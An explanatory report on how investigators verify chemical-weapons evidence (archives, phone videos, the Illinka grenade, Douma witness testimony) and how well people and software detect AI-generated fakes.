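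The OPCW can compare the documents with the weapons it finds. In May 2026 its inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions in Syria, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. The UN's disarmament chief credited the discovery to the new government's documents and access. By September the OPCW had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). If a ledger lists the serial numbers of bombs that inspectors later dig up, that is good evidence that whoever wrote it knew what was in the stockpile.

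But the new government controls both the ledgers and the places where the bombs lay, so somebody could have copied the numbers afterwards. Comparing the papers with records outside Syria is safer. Sheikhani said the old government used shell companies in various countries to import ingredients, and those companies' banks and suppliers may still have invoices. The OPCW also has files from the inspections that began in 2013.

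The size of the archive helps show that it is genuine, because a real bureaucracy records one delivery in several places, perhaps a factory's output book, a driver's travel order and a warehouse receipt. AI could write all three consistently, but somebody would still have to produce old paper, matching stamps and the handwriting of many clerks. Slipping a few false papers into a genuine archive would be much easier than faking an entire one.

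Random sampling is good at detecting widespread forgery in an archive but nearly useless for finding a single planted document. If experts examine 300 documents chosen at random from 100,000 and find no forgeries, they can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the archive is forged. But 1% is 1,000 documents, and a single false order would have only a 0.3% chance of being in the sample.

Just reading the papers could take years. In early 2003 the IAEA analysed 2,000 pages from an Iraqi scientist's home within about a month and was planning to add analysts and translators, UN News reported in *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*. At that pace, 60,000 pages would take about two and a half years. AI can translate and sort the papers much faster, and look for gaps in numbered series, which may mean someone has removed something. But it can mistranslate, so someone who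 knows Arabic should read the original of any paper that a finding relies on.

An order to carry out an attack should therefore get its own investigation, even if the rest of the archive appears genuine. The experts could compare the officer's signature with those on his leave forms and supply requests, which nobody had much reason to forge, and check whether his unit was at the location given in the order that day.

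## How is a video from a stranger's phone checked?

Investigators have to judge an anonymous video by what it shows and how it reached them. Often nobody can find the person who filmed it. There is also no known sample to compare it with, as there is when experts check an officer's signature against those on his leave forms.

The UN's guidance on checking such videos is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, published in 2020 with a final edition in 2022. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, after more than 150 consultations. The protocol is not binding, and it recommends methods rather than particular software because software changes quickly.

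### Saving it before it disappears

Platforms often delete violent footage for breaking their rules, and people delete their own posts. Investigators therefore save a video after a quick check that it is relevant and plausible, and verify it thoroughly later. For material that may go to court, the minimum OHCHR sets is the web address, the page's source code and a dated screenshot of the whole page. Ideally investigators also save the video file, the comments and the uploader's profile, and calculate a hash. They note who collected the material, on which computer and under what online identity, and make sure the computer's clock is right.

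These steps help show that investigators didn't alter the video after finding it, but they can't show whether it was genuine when it went online. In the tear-gas case of November 2026, Russia's envoy dismissed a post from a Telegram channel that no longer exists. If investigators saved the page this way, they have good evidence that the channel carried the post on the day they saved it. A copy from an outside archive would be stronger evidence, because Russia has no reason to trust the investigators' own copy.

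Investigators keep one untouched copy of the video and work on another. OHCHR passes on computer specialists' usual advice to keep at least three copies on two kinds of storage, with one in a different place. Staff should also recalculate the hashes of some randomly chosen files from time to time, since stored files can become corrupted without anyone touching them.

### Finding the source, the place and the time

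Next, investigators look for the earliest copy. If the same video was online in 2019, it can't show an attack in 2024. Failing to find an older copy proves much less, because someone may have deleted one or sent the video privately before anyone posted it. OHCHR therefore tells investigators to write "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online".

The uploader's other posts help too. An account that claims to be in a besieged town but has only ever posted from another country is a poor source. Investigators also ask who pays the uploader and whether he has ties to one side. They don't necessarily need his name, because they may be able to verify the content without it.

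Analysts work out where a video was filmed by matching buildings, hills or road junctions with maps and satellite pictures. This rules out footage from somewhere else, but not an old video from the same street or a scene staged there. Comparing the weather in the video with records can rule out some days, but a clear sky in August rules out very few.

Shadows give a more precise time once the place is known. Around midday in southern Ukraine in October, the sun's direction changes by about 18 degrees an hour, so an analyst who can measure a shadow's direction to within 5 degrees can work out the time to within about 17 minutes, if the date is right. Shadows are worse for working out the date. A fence post there casts a midday shadow of almost the same length on 12 October as on 1 March, so the analyst has to look at the leaves and grass as well.

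Comparing the video with other footage is the best protection against an invented event. If three people filmed one explosion from different streets, the smoke, sound and passing cars should match in all three videos. OHCHR warns about circular reporting, in which several accounts repeat one original and appear to confirm it. It also wants trained experts, not ordinary investigators, to identify people from their faces or the way they walk.

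Experts can disagree about whether a phone video is genuine. In August 2009 the British programme Channel 4 News broadcast phone footage that appeared to show Sri Lankan soldiers shooting bound prisoners. The exiled journalists who released it said a soldier had filmed it that January. Sri Lanka's government called it a fake and produced experts who agreed. Philip Alston, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, commissioned three specialists, in firearms, forensic pathology and video. They judged the recoil of the weapon and the reactions of the bodies consistent with real shootings and found no sign of editing. In January 2010 Alston announced that their reports strongly suggested the video was authentic.

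One detail the specialists could not explain was a date stored in the file, 17 July 2009, about six months after the supposed filming. Somebody may have copied or converted the file that day. A rule that metadata must match the account of the filming would have excluded a video that three kinds of expert evidence supported.

### The grenade by the well

The OPCW's best-documented example involves a grenade that landed at a Ukrainian border post near Illinka on 12 October 2024. Ukraine handed over the files, so the team did not have to trace an anonymous uploader, but it still had to establish the place and time.

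At about 18:00 guards in a dugout heard a drone, a clap, an object hitting the ground and a whistling sound. One went outside, smelled something like pepper and felt his nose and eyes burn. At 18:12 the post reported a dropped grenade. At 18:32 someone there photographed it with a phone. A nine-second video of it went up the reporting chain through a messaging platform the same day. At 20:18 the security service ordered an investigation.

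The photograph shows the grenade beside a concrete wall, with blackened plants near its top. A witness said it lay by the wall of a cylindrical well at a water pumping station, which gave investigators a landmark. The guards had moved the grenade before investigators arrived on 19 October, but they took soil from beside the well. The OPCW reported that this soil contained CS, while soil from about five metres away did not.

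The soil is the strongest evidence that the photograph was not faked or staged. Someone who had faked the picture, or placed a spent grenade against the wall, would also have had to contaminate the ground there. On 14 October, two more CS grenades landed about five metres from the first, so some of the CS by the well could have come from them, though the clean control sample makes that less likely.

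The light in a photograph can also be checked against its stated time. The sun set there at about 18:00 that day, so a photograph taken at 18:32 should show dusk or the glare of a flash. Sharp daylight shadows would mean that the time was wrong. The OPCW didn't mention making this check, but it printed the photograph, so readers can make it themselves. It also didn't say whether it had interviewed the photographer. The guard whose account it published had taken no pictures.

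### "With certainty"

In its first report on Ukraine, in November 2024, the OPCW stated that metadata "serves to identify with certainty" the date, time, equipment and location of a digital photo or video. This is wrong as a general claim. People can edit metadata, and a phone records the date, time and location from its own clock and its own estimate of its position. Either can be wrong by accident, as with the Ukrainian cameras that lost the date after a battery change.

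The team did compare the metadata with other evidence, and some of that evidence was much better.

Ukraine supplied custody forms and lists of hashes for three storage cards. The published inventory includes the cameras' system files as well as the videos. For one type of camera it also lists a thumbnail and a low-resolution copy of each video, so someone who replaced a video would have had to replace those too. This gives a little more protection, but only against changes made after Ukraine calculated the hashes. The OPCW published the file names without the hashes. If it had published both, anyone could later check that a video shown in court was the one the team received, and the hashes would not have revealed its content.

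The inventory also contains what is almost certainly a typing error. It lists five interview recordings, numbered in sequence, for five guards, but the transcript entries for the second and fifth guards refer to the same recording, and no transcript is listed for the last recording. Comparing records ought to catch this.

The strongest additional evidence is the messages on the guards' phones, which OPCW staff filmed and compared with the official account. A message normally leaves a record on the sender's phone, on the recipient's and often with the company that runs the service, so anyone inserting one later would have to fake or account for all of these records. The company's records would have been a check outside Ukraine's control, but the OPCW didn't report asking any company for them.

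Interviews are useful because a witness may contradict the files. This seems to have happened with the two grenades of 14 October, although the OPCW did not comment on it. According to the official record, at 13:03 the post reported two grenades attached to each other. The group's leader told the OPCW that he heard a drone at 13:00, put on his mask and waited about 20 minutes before he went outside and saw them. He may have misjudged the wait, or someone may have merged a first alarm and a later message into one entry. The team had a photograph from that day with metadata it considered verified, but it published only the date. The time would have helped to show which account was closer to the truth.

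The times fit better in the case of 28 February 2025. The phone pictures of the burned drone were taken between 12:12 and 12:14, and a witness remembered that the order to take them came at around 12:15. The guard who intercepted the drone's video also recognised the power lines across the Dnieper on his screen. This is the landmark method, but here it depended on one man's memory of what he saw.

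Together, these comparisons make it unlikely that Ukraine invented the files weeks later. They are weaker evidence that Ukraine didn't stage the scene at the time, because the phones, cards, forms and witnesses all came from the Ukrainian side.

Both 2025 reports kept the sentence but dropped "with certainty". The June report, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), added that the files were consistent with the witnesses' testimony. In the February report, the team used "with certainty" once elsewhere, to express doubt about the date of the soldier's picture from Mariivka.

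The new wording is better but still a little too strong, because metadata contain only what the device or a later editor put there. All three reports also state that the team verified the authenticity of the files, but they don't describe the test. "Authenticity" is ambiguous. OHCHR points out that archivists call a file authentic if it hasn't changed since it was collected, which is different from what lawyers mean.

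### What the OPCW's advisers had recommended

Years earlier, the OPCW's director general had asked a group of scientific advisers which technologies could help ensure chain of custody and verify authenticity, especially for digital images and video. The group began work in February 2018 and gave its answers in the OPCW's *Investigative Science and Technology* (2019), published that December.

The group's formal recommendations were mostly about custody. It recommended electronic trackers that travel with samples, and suggested considering a blockchain, a shared log that people can add to but can't easily alter. A blockchain would show when somebody registered a video, but a fake could be registered just as easily. Only one of the group's 36 recommendations deals directly with judging whether digital material from open sources is authentic. In it, the group advised the OPCW to keep strengthening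 its ties with outside experts.

The group had better ideas about how to record evidence. In Syria, the OPCW had given government staff sealed video cameras with satellite positioning, which they used to film destruction work at places too dangerous for inspectors. The group wanted more tools of this kind, including phone apps that record when and where someone took a picture. It also proposed that anonymous outside specialists review the technical findings of an investigation.

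Some of the 2019 proposals have been carried out. The OPCW set up a group on chemical profiling in 2024. OPCW teams in Ukraine received hashes and custody forms for storage cards, and compared footage from several cameras. But the first pictures from the trenches came from a guard's own phone or the post's service phone. The approach proposed in 2019 would have helped most with those pictures, because they covered the days before investigators arrived.

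### What AI makes easier

A common kind of false war footage is real footage with a false label, and searching for older copies often exposes it. A newly generated video has no older copy to find, and it is cheap to make. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) estimates that the cost of faking a one-minute video of someone talking fell by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between 2022 and 2026.

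The checks do not all suffer equally.

| Check | What generative AI makes easier | What still costs a forger effort |
|---|---|---|
| Older copies and the uploader | A new fake with no older copy to find | An account with years of believable posts from the area |
| Landmarks | A recognisable real place in the background | Getting recent changes to the place right |
| Shadows and weather | A scene that fits the chosen day and hour | Little, since both are public knowledge |
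| Other footage | Several clips of the same invented event | Keeping small details the same in all of them, and hoping no real footage contradicts them |
| Phones and messages | Convincing message texts | Matching records on several people's phones |
| Traces on the ground | Nothing | Damage and chemicals in the right places |

A consistent scene used to be fairly good evidence that a video was genuine, because inventing one took skill and time. It is now much weaker evidence unless it includes something a forger couldn't have known, such as a hole in a wall that appears in no public picture and that inspectors later find. Poor quality doesn't show that a video is genuine either. INTERPOL warned police in 2026 that fakes can include deliberate imperfections, and advised them to establish what is real from the start, as well as look for fakes. Software detectors make mistakes, so they can't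 replace these checks.

How much AI matters also depends on where the event supposedly happened. If someone invents an explosion in a city square at noon, hundreds of people with phones would have been there, so the lack of other reports is evidence against it. Only a handful of guards were at the post near Illinka, and nobody outside Ukraine's forces could have filmed the grenade on the ground. Most of the tear-gas incidents Ukraine has reported are probably like that. In such cases inspectors gain more by reaching the person who filmed the clip than by studying it again, but they need to reach him before he replaces his phone or rain washes the traces out of the soil.

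## How is testimony tested?

Inspectors who reach the person behind a clip can question him. He may lie, misremember or repeat what somebody frightened him into saying, so they have to test his account too.

### In the interview room

Investigators look for people who saw, heard or felt the event themselves. After the chlorine attack reported in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission interviewed 39 people: four physicians, seven medical support staff and 28 other witnesses. According to its *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), 13 of the interviews took place in Damascus, which the accused government controlled. Only three of the 39 were women, although many families had been sheltering together in basements.

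Missions often find witnesses through local groups, which may have their own interests. The IIT, which later investigated who was responsible for the Douma attack, paid these groups nothing and required them to ensure that nobody had pressured the witnesses (OPCW, 2023). A mission can't fully check whether witnesses were pressured, so it also needs some whom it found by other routes.

In Douma the interviewers explained the process, asked for consent to record, and had each witness sign a form. They then used *free recall*, in which witnesses tell the whole story in their own words before anyone asks follow-up questions. An open question such as "What did you notice?" doesn't suggest an answer the way "Did you smell chlorine?" does. Some witnesses compared the smell to local cleaning products called "Clor" and "Flash", only much stronger. Others described a strong, unpleasant smell unlike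 chlorine.

Interviewers see witnesses separately to keep them from adopting each other's accounts. They also keep officials out of the room, as the OPCW did after the Illinka attack. But Ukraine's security service had already interviewed the five guards from the post two days after the grenade fell, and keeping officials out later can't undo any influence from an earlier interview.

Interpreters can also change a witness's meaning by accident. The IIT has professional translators turn the recording into a full English transcript, which it compares with what the interpreter said at the time.

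### Checking one account against another

The IIT used fourteen witness statements to place the Douma attack between 19:10 and 19:38. Flight observation records showed at least five helicopters of the suspected type circling over the town in that period. The match is good evidence of when the attack happened, provided that the spotters and the witnesses had not shared information.

Two agreeing sources may not be enough. At least two sources told the IIT that Syrian officers at the Dumayr airbase had discussed using chlorine munitions that evening. The team called this information credible, and it fitted what they had learned about earlier attacks, but they could not corroborate it to the required standard, so they did not rely on it.

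Medical records are often a better check, because staff write them before anyone disputes the event. The hospital in Douma had none for that night because it had too few staff to register patients. The mission entered the town two weeks later, after the dead had been buried, so it could not examine the bodies either.

Blood samples were more useful, mainly for ruling out a nerve agent. The mission had plasma samples from 11 people, four taken by its own team and seven handed over by witnesses. The laboratories found no trace of a nerve agent, which mattered because some early reports had mentioned sarin. Chlorine doesn't leave as reliable a mark in the blood, and the mission said it could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical. It relied on traces in the buildings to conclude that the chemical was probably chlorine.

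Syria complained that it had not received the blood samples. OPCW (2019) replied that the samples could reveal who the witnesses were. That was a good reason to withhold them from the accused government, but it meant that Syria could not repeat the tests. An agreed laboratory in a third country could have repeated them without learning any names.

The witnesses also contradicted one another. Some medical staff said their patients were suffering from smoke and dust and did not look like victims of a chemical attack. Others described foaming at the mouth and a strong smell on clothes. Some witnesses reported as many as 50 bodies on the floor of the emergency department, while others said nobody had died in the hospital that day.

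The OPCW published these accounts side by side in a composite summary. Critics of the investigation objected in a *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* that the OPCW had merged the testimony into a single account without analysing the gaps and discrepancies. The OPCW did not hide the disagreements, but the critics were right that it did little to explain them. Readers can't tell how many people gave each version, or whether most of the doubters were interviewed in Damascus, which would suggest that fear had influenced them.

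The OPCW withheld that information to protect witnesses. Syrian officials may well have known who had attended the Damascus interviews, so labelling each statement with its interview location could have exposed witnesses. The OPCW could probably have published how many people gave each version without much risk.

### The boy from Douma

Russian state television relied on one witness to argue that a video from the Douma hospital was staged. About eleven days after the attack, the channel Rossiya-1 broadcast an interview with Hassan Diab, an 11-year-old boy it presented as the child being doused with water in the video. He said his family had been hiding in a basement when they heard a call to go to the hospital, where somebody grabbed him, poured water on him and laid him beside other patients, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Syrian Chemical Attack Videos Were Staged*. Russia's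 ambassador to the UN planned to show the interview to the Security Council.

The Intercept (2018) worked out where the crew had filmed the broadcast. At the start, the boy and his father walk past a building with a distinctive arch, a tiled floor and a stone door frame. People who knew Damascus recognised the Syrian Army Officers Club. Internet users found the same features in a photograph on the Syrian defence ministry's website and in pictures from the architects who had refurbished the club. Another picture, on Facebook, showed a poster of President Assad that was partly visible in the broadcast.

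The correspondent, Evgeny Poddubnyy, admitted recording the interview in Damascus, near a hotel next door to the club, but denied using the club itself. Three uniformed men in the background were Russian military advisers, who he said were on their way to a café. He guaranteed that nobody had pressured the boy or his father.

Authenticating the recording would not have exposed any of this, because the boy was real, the words were his, and any signature the camera added would have been valid. Signed location data might have shown that the crew was in Damascus, but only if the broadcaster had chosen to publish it. Investigators found this out with the same methods they use on video from an unknown source.

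The location makes the boy's statement very weak evidence, though it doesn't prove that anyone coerced him, and The Intercept did not establish that anyone had. A child at a club belonging to the accused army, with its Russian allies walking past, would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true. In statistical terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the interview should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction.

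The boy's account would not have disproved the attack even if every word was true, because it was about the hospital, and most of the reported deaths were in and around an apartment building he did not mention. One of the OPCW's own witnesses told a similar story about the hospital. A man who didn't work there came in shouting "Chemical! Chemical!", people panicked, and bystanders began undressing and washing patients. The OPCW also noted that none of the children being washed or given oxygen in photographs from the hospital appeared to be ill. A frightened crowd could have washed people who had not breathed any gas.

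The American broadcaster VOA reported that Russian representatives brought him to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague on 26 April 2018. Russia said that 16 people took part in the briefing there and that the mission had already interviewed ten of them in Damascus. The OPCW refused to confirm or deny interviewing any of them, and treated what they said at the briefing like any other video found online.

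That was sensible, since a briefing organised by a government with a stake in the outcome is not an interview. Russia still had a reasonable argument that investigators should want to question an identifiable person from a disputed video. The OPCW's silence protected any witnesses among the 16, but it also meant that outsiders couldn't check whether it had tried to question them.

A fair interview would have needed a specialist in questioning children, a room without officials, and some assurance that the family would be safe afterwards. Holding the interview abroad would not have been enough if the family then had to go home to a town that the Syrian government controlled. Assad has since fallen, and Diab would now be about 19. Anyone who interviews him today has less reason to worry about the old government, but has to allow for the eight years that have passed and for the new government's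 own interest in what he says.

### When inspectors cannot get in

Governments often keep investigators out. *Restricted Access Interviews* (Gavshon and Rice, 2021) reported that more than two-thirds of recent investigations supported by the UN human rights office had been refused entry or faced serious restrictions. Iran and Sudan have refused entry to UN fact-finding missions. The Sudan mission met refugees in Chad, Kenya and Uganda instead. The UN commission on Ukraine can interview people in Ukrainian-held territory, but Russia doesn't cooperate with it.

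Refugees can talk more freely than people at home, though some have relatives there whom the government could punish, and those who fled may not be typical. In 2013, a UN commission on North Korea interviewed over 240 witnesses, most of them refugees, and heard more than 80 in public. One of the best known, Shin Dong-hyuk, admitted in January 2015 that parts of his life story were wrong, including which prison camp some events happened in. The commission had many other witnesses to the camps, so its findings did not depend on him. Its chair, Michael Kirby, wrote in the foreword to Gavshon and Rice's guide that every inquiry will meet witnesses who tell an imperfect truth.

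An interview by video is a weaker substitute for one in person. The IIT held a few, where it could protect the witness, but never relied on them alone. In its *Guidelines on Remote Interviewing* (2021), the Institute for International Criminal Investigations, which trains investigators, strongly discourages video interviews with people in unsafe places, insiders and anyone critically important to the case, unless the investigators meet strict conditions. It advises against ever interviewing children by video. This is a problem for a mission that has been refused entry, because insiders and people in danger are often the witnesses it most needs to hear.

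Someone off camera may be threatening the witness, so IICI suggests that in some cases the interviewer ask for a full view of the room at the start. It also recommends having a trusted local helper on site and, ideally, keeping a written log of every interruption to the call. The guidelines include confirming the witness's identity in the interview plan but don't mention cloned faces or voices.

Cloning has already fooled people in business. In early 2024 Hong Kong police reported that an employee had paid out about 200 million Hong Kong dollars after a video call on which all the other participants were fakes. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed it was the victim. A mission is an easier target in one respect, because investigators have usually never met the witness, whereas the employee thought he recognised his colleagues.

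An impostor may not need AI. In April 2021 several European politicians held video calls with a man they took for Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. News reports called him a deepfake. Two Russian pranksters then said that one of them had simply worn make-up.

Inspectors gain little by studying a witness's video for flaws. They do better to independently find and question people who know the witness, and to have a helper sit with him during the call. The risk then shifts to the helper, who could be dishonest or could be arrested for helping.

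Coached witnesses are hard to detect. Investigators used to be suspicious when several people told a story in the same words, but AI can now write 20 witnesses consistent accounts that are each worded differently. A program could also listen to the questions during an interview and show the witness answers on a screen. Investigators can keep some facts out of their published reports, such as which door was blocked, and ask each witness to sketch the place, because coaches can only prepare witnesses for details they know about.

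If a mission can't confirm who was on the call, it can still use the conversation as a lead. If the caller says where a cylinder is buried, for example, inspectors can check that location without trusting him.

### Hiding a witness's face

International criminal courts have long distorted the faces and voices of protected witnesses in public broadcasts while the judges see and hear the real person. AI can replace a face instead of blurring it. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) put volunteers' faces over those of more than 20 people fleeing anti-gay persecution, so viewers could still see fear or hesitation that a blur would have hidden.

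Disguising a witness's recording alters it, so its hash no longer matches the original's, and an accused government can say that the witness never existed. An error in the voice software could also change a word.

A mission can resolve much of the doubt about a disguised interview by hashing the original recording on the day of the interview and publishing the hash, so that a court can check the original later. It then makes the disguised version from a copy, labels that version as altered and records which software it used. An outside examiner who has seen both versions can certify that the words are the same and that nobody has made undisclosed cuts.

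The original has to stay somewhere secure until then. The IIT already keeps its files on a network with no outside connection and records access in a log that nobody can change. IICI advises interviewers not to leave a copy with the witness, partly because he might show it to other witnesses and influence their accounts.

Replacing a witness's face doesn't hide identifying details in what she says. A woman who mentions that she was the only nurse on duty has identified herself, so editors may have to remove the sentence, and the examiner has to report the cut. Before asking for consent, the mission also has to decide who may open the original. A witness might agree to show her face to a judge but not to the government she is accusing.

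## How good are AI fakes, and can software detect them?

Software that replaces a witness's face with a volunteer's can also fabricate a witness. By late 2026, people trying to tell the best generators' images from real photographs by eye did no better than chance. Detection software did well on the material its makers had tested it on but often failed on other material.

### What people can tell by eye

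Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested how well people can tell real photographs from AI fakes, using the kind of pictures submitted in everyday disputes, such as those of dented cars, spoilt food, broken phones and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs, had an AI model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 fake counterparts. The 136 participants, all members of the public, were right 64.8% of the time. On pictures from the two strongest generators they were right 48.5% and 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. A photograph of a grenade in a trench is similar, in that it shows an ordinary object in poor light.

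People do little better with video. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 short clips, half of them real, and the viewers judged 60% correctly. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. Clips animated from a still picture were the easiest to spot as fake, at 79%. The study used only six clips of each generated kind, so these gaps may partly reflect the researchers' choice of clips and programs.

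*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) addresses the problem closest to an inspectorate's. Liang, Ma and colleagues collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. They gave nine video generators the first frame and a description of each clip, and the generators produced 16,056 fake continuations. This method imitates a common deception on social media, in which someone turns a genuine photograph of a crisis into a false video.

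Twenty reviewers labelled the fakes as generated 60.3% of the time, ranging from 76% for the easiest generator to detect to 41% for the hardest, Seedance 2.0. Five reviewers in a row took 633 of the fakes for real. Reviewers also labelled real footage as generated 22.8% of the time. These false alarms matter as much to an inspectorate as missed fakes, because the rejected video may be the only one of an attack.

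Filters on commercial generators did little to prevent this. The five commercial services returned 8,736 of the 9,150 clips the researchers requested, or about 95%, though many requests were for harmless scenes such as rocket launches. The generated clips had no sound and lasted two to eight seconds. Some real evidence is nearly as short, such as the Ukrainian guards' nine-second video of the grenade by the well near Illinka.

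The quality of voice fakes is harder to quantify. INTERPOL's 2026 guideline for police described software that swaps a face or voice during a live call. It also described inserting a cloned word or sentence into a genuine recording, a change that even trained listeners may miss. The OPCW could not verify recordings said to be of a helicopter pilot over Kafr Zeita, and these would be much easier to fake today than in 2016. INTERPOL cited a review of 56 studies, which found that people were roughly 55% accurate at spotting fakes across all kinds of media and that training helped only a little.

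These studies measure quick judgments by people who could not check anything. Investigators should do better, because they can look for the building on a map or ask for the phone that recorded the material. But they shouldn't trust their eye just because they feel sure. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

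### What detectors look for

A detector is a program that has learned from many real and generated examples and gives each new file a score. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) combines three kinds of trace:

- oddities within a single frame, such as an unnatural texture
- regular patterns in the finest detail of the picture, which show up when software separates coarse detail from fine
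- the way each patch of the picture moves from one frame to the next, which may not match how solid objects move

Some detectors instead use a model to rebuild the video, then examine the errors in the copy. These errors tend to differ between camera footage and generated footage.

Most of these traces are faint. When a platform compresses a video, it discards fine detail that viewers won't miss, including much of this evidence. INTERPOL also pointed out that many tools look for entirely synthetic files, so they may miss a small AI-made insertion in a genuine recording.

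Unfamiliar generators are the other big problem, because a detector learns the patterns of the programs that made its training examples. The detector that combines three traces correctly classified 86% of clips from one generator that was not in its training data, but did much worse on clips from newer ones, including Sora and Veo. On an outside collection, it correctly classified 97% of one group of clips but only 37% of another, in which a generator had animated still images.

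A detector can also rely on the wrong cues. Two versions of Skyra, an AI model trained specifically to spot generated video, were tested on the 633 clips that had fooled every reviewer, paired with the real originals. They scored 72% and 74.5%, where 50% is guessing. When Liang and colleagues replaced the time labels that accompany the frames with plain frame numbers, both versions fell to 53.7%, so Skyra had apparently been relying on the labels more than on the pictures.

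### How detectors score

Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%.

Freely available detectors performed worse on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that had circulated online in 2024, than in earlier tests. Their AUC, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, was 45% to 50% lower. Two general video classifiers in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) averaged 52% and 56% across eleven generators.

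Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on their crisis clips. The table compares each detector's AUC on an earlier public test with its lowest and highest AUC across the nine generators.

| Detector | Earlier public test | Crisis clips, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| ReStraV | 98.6% | 42.5% to 68.3% |
| ForgeLens | 92.9% | 48.1% to 69.6% |
| UnivFD | 89.9% | 32.7% to 51.2% |
| DeCoF | 81.5% | 55.2% to 72.1% |
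| CNNSpot | 81.4% | 31.9% to 64.0% |
| D3 | 77.7% | 24.4% to 58.0% |
| NPR | 67.6% | 44.3% to 58.6% |

A score well below 50% means that the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real footage. Reversing its answers wouldn't reliably fix this, because the scores vary by generator. D3 scored 24% on one generator and 58% on another, and an investigator doesn't know which generator made a given file. Earlier rankings were not much help in choosing a detector either. Among the six detectors compared in the same earlier test, UnivFD fell from second to sixth and NPR rose from last to third.

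When Liang and colleagues set the detectors to flag no more than 5% of the real clips, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of all files at random would catch about as many.

General-purpose AI models did slightly better. The strongest one tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged about 63% accuracy across real and fake clips. When the researchers simulated what happens to videos as they spread on social media, the share of fakes that specially trained AI models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. That is another reason for inspectors to get the original file from the phone rather than a copy from Telegram.

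Some newer results are better. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) presents a detector based on rebuilding the video. On one test collection its AUC was 97.4% before compression and 97.1% after moderate compression, and on another it stayed above 92% under strong compression. So compression alone doesn't necessarily make a detector fail. But ReStraV had scored nearly 99% before it was tested on the crisis clips, and nobody should rely on the new detector until outsiders have tested it on similar clips.

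*ExposeAnyone* (2026) detects fakes by modelling how a particular person's face moves as they speak. It averaged 94% AUC on videos from the generator Sora 2, where earlier detectors failed, though the test covered only three well-known people. An inspectorate could use a method like this on a video of a minister, whose real speeches are easy to find. It would be far less useful for a witness who has never been filmed before.

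### What a flag is worth

Even a detector that works well can mislead an investigator if few of the files are fake. Suppose an inspectorate holds 1,000 files, of which 20 are fake, and its detector is right 90% of the time on both real and fake files. It would flag 18 of the 20 fakes, but also 98 of the 980 real files. Only 18 of the 116 flagged files, or about 16%, would be fake.

How often a flag is correct depends heavily on how many of the files are fake. The forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content people widely view online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. If half of the 1,000 files were fake, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 50 real files, so 90% of its flags would be correct. Files that arrive with hashes and custody forms probably include far fewer fakes than a social media feed, but no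 inspectorate has published a figure.

A better detector helps, but even an accurate one flags many real files when fakes are rare. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva give the example of a tool that catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real files. With 20 fakes in 1,000 files, about a third of the files it flagged would be genuine. If the detector instead caught 5% of fakes and flagged 5% of real files, about what Liang and colleagues measured, it would flag one fake and 49 real files. A flagged file would then be no more likely to be fake than any other.

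A detector that flags no real files in a small test may still flag some in use. Tan and colleagues tested four AI models on 200 real photographs, and none of the models called a real photograph fake. But a model that wrongly flags 1.5% of real photographs would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a sample that small. At that error rate, it would wrongly flag about 15 real files among the inspectorate's 1,000. The models caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator, and at that rate a model would correctly flag about one fake in the same files.

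An investigator can properly use a flag to decide which files to put through the usual checks first. In the opening example, the 116 flagged files contain 18 of the 20 fakes, so close checks on 12% of the files would find 90% of the fakes. He shouldn't reject a file because it was flagged, or cite the flag in a report as proof of forgery. INTERPOL considers detectors unreliable as standalone tools, partly because their results are hard to explain or repeat. It also advises police not to dismiss a partly altered file outright, since the rest may be genuine and important.

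The absence of a flag doesn't prove a file genuine either. The 884 unflagged files in the example still include two fakes, and a finding might rest on one of them. Before relying on a detector, an inspectorate could check how often it raises false alarms on such material by running it on footage that its own staff had filmed in the same area, with similar phones, and sent through the same messaging service.

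Tan and colleagues found that the four AI models they tested tended to make the same mistakes, while people's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models'. Checking evidence with several models therefore adds less than it seems to, and one trained person and one model make a better pair of checks than two models.

### Fakes from recent wars

Most wartime fakes that fact-checkers have exposed were aimed at the public. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-made emergency alerts and false official messages circulated in Iran alongside real ones. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes people trying to work out whether a warning was fake or meant that a bombardment was coming. In a submission about AI-generated video from that conflict to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, the human rights group WITNESS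 argued that such material often overwhelms fact-checkers and shows the limits of detection.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, fakes and false claims of fakery both spread. An Iranian newspaper published an altered satellite picture of an American radar, while some opposition accounts dismissed a genuine photograph of graves in Minab as AI-made.

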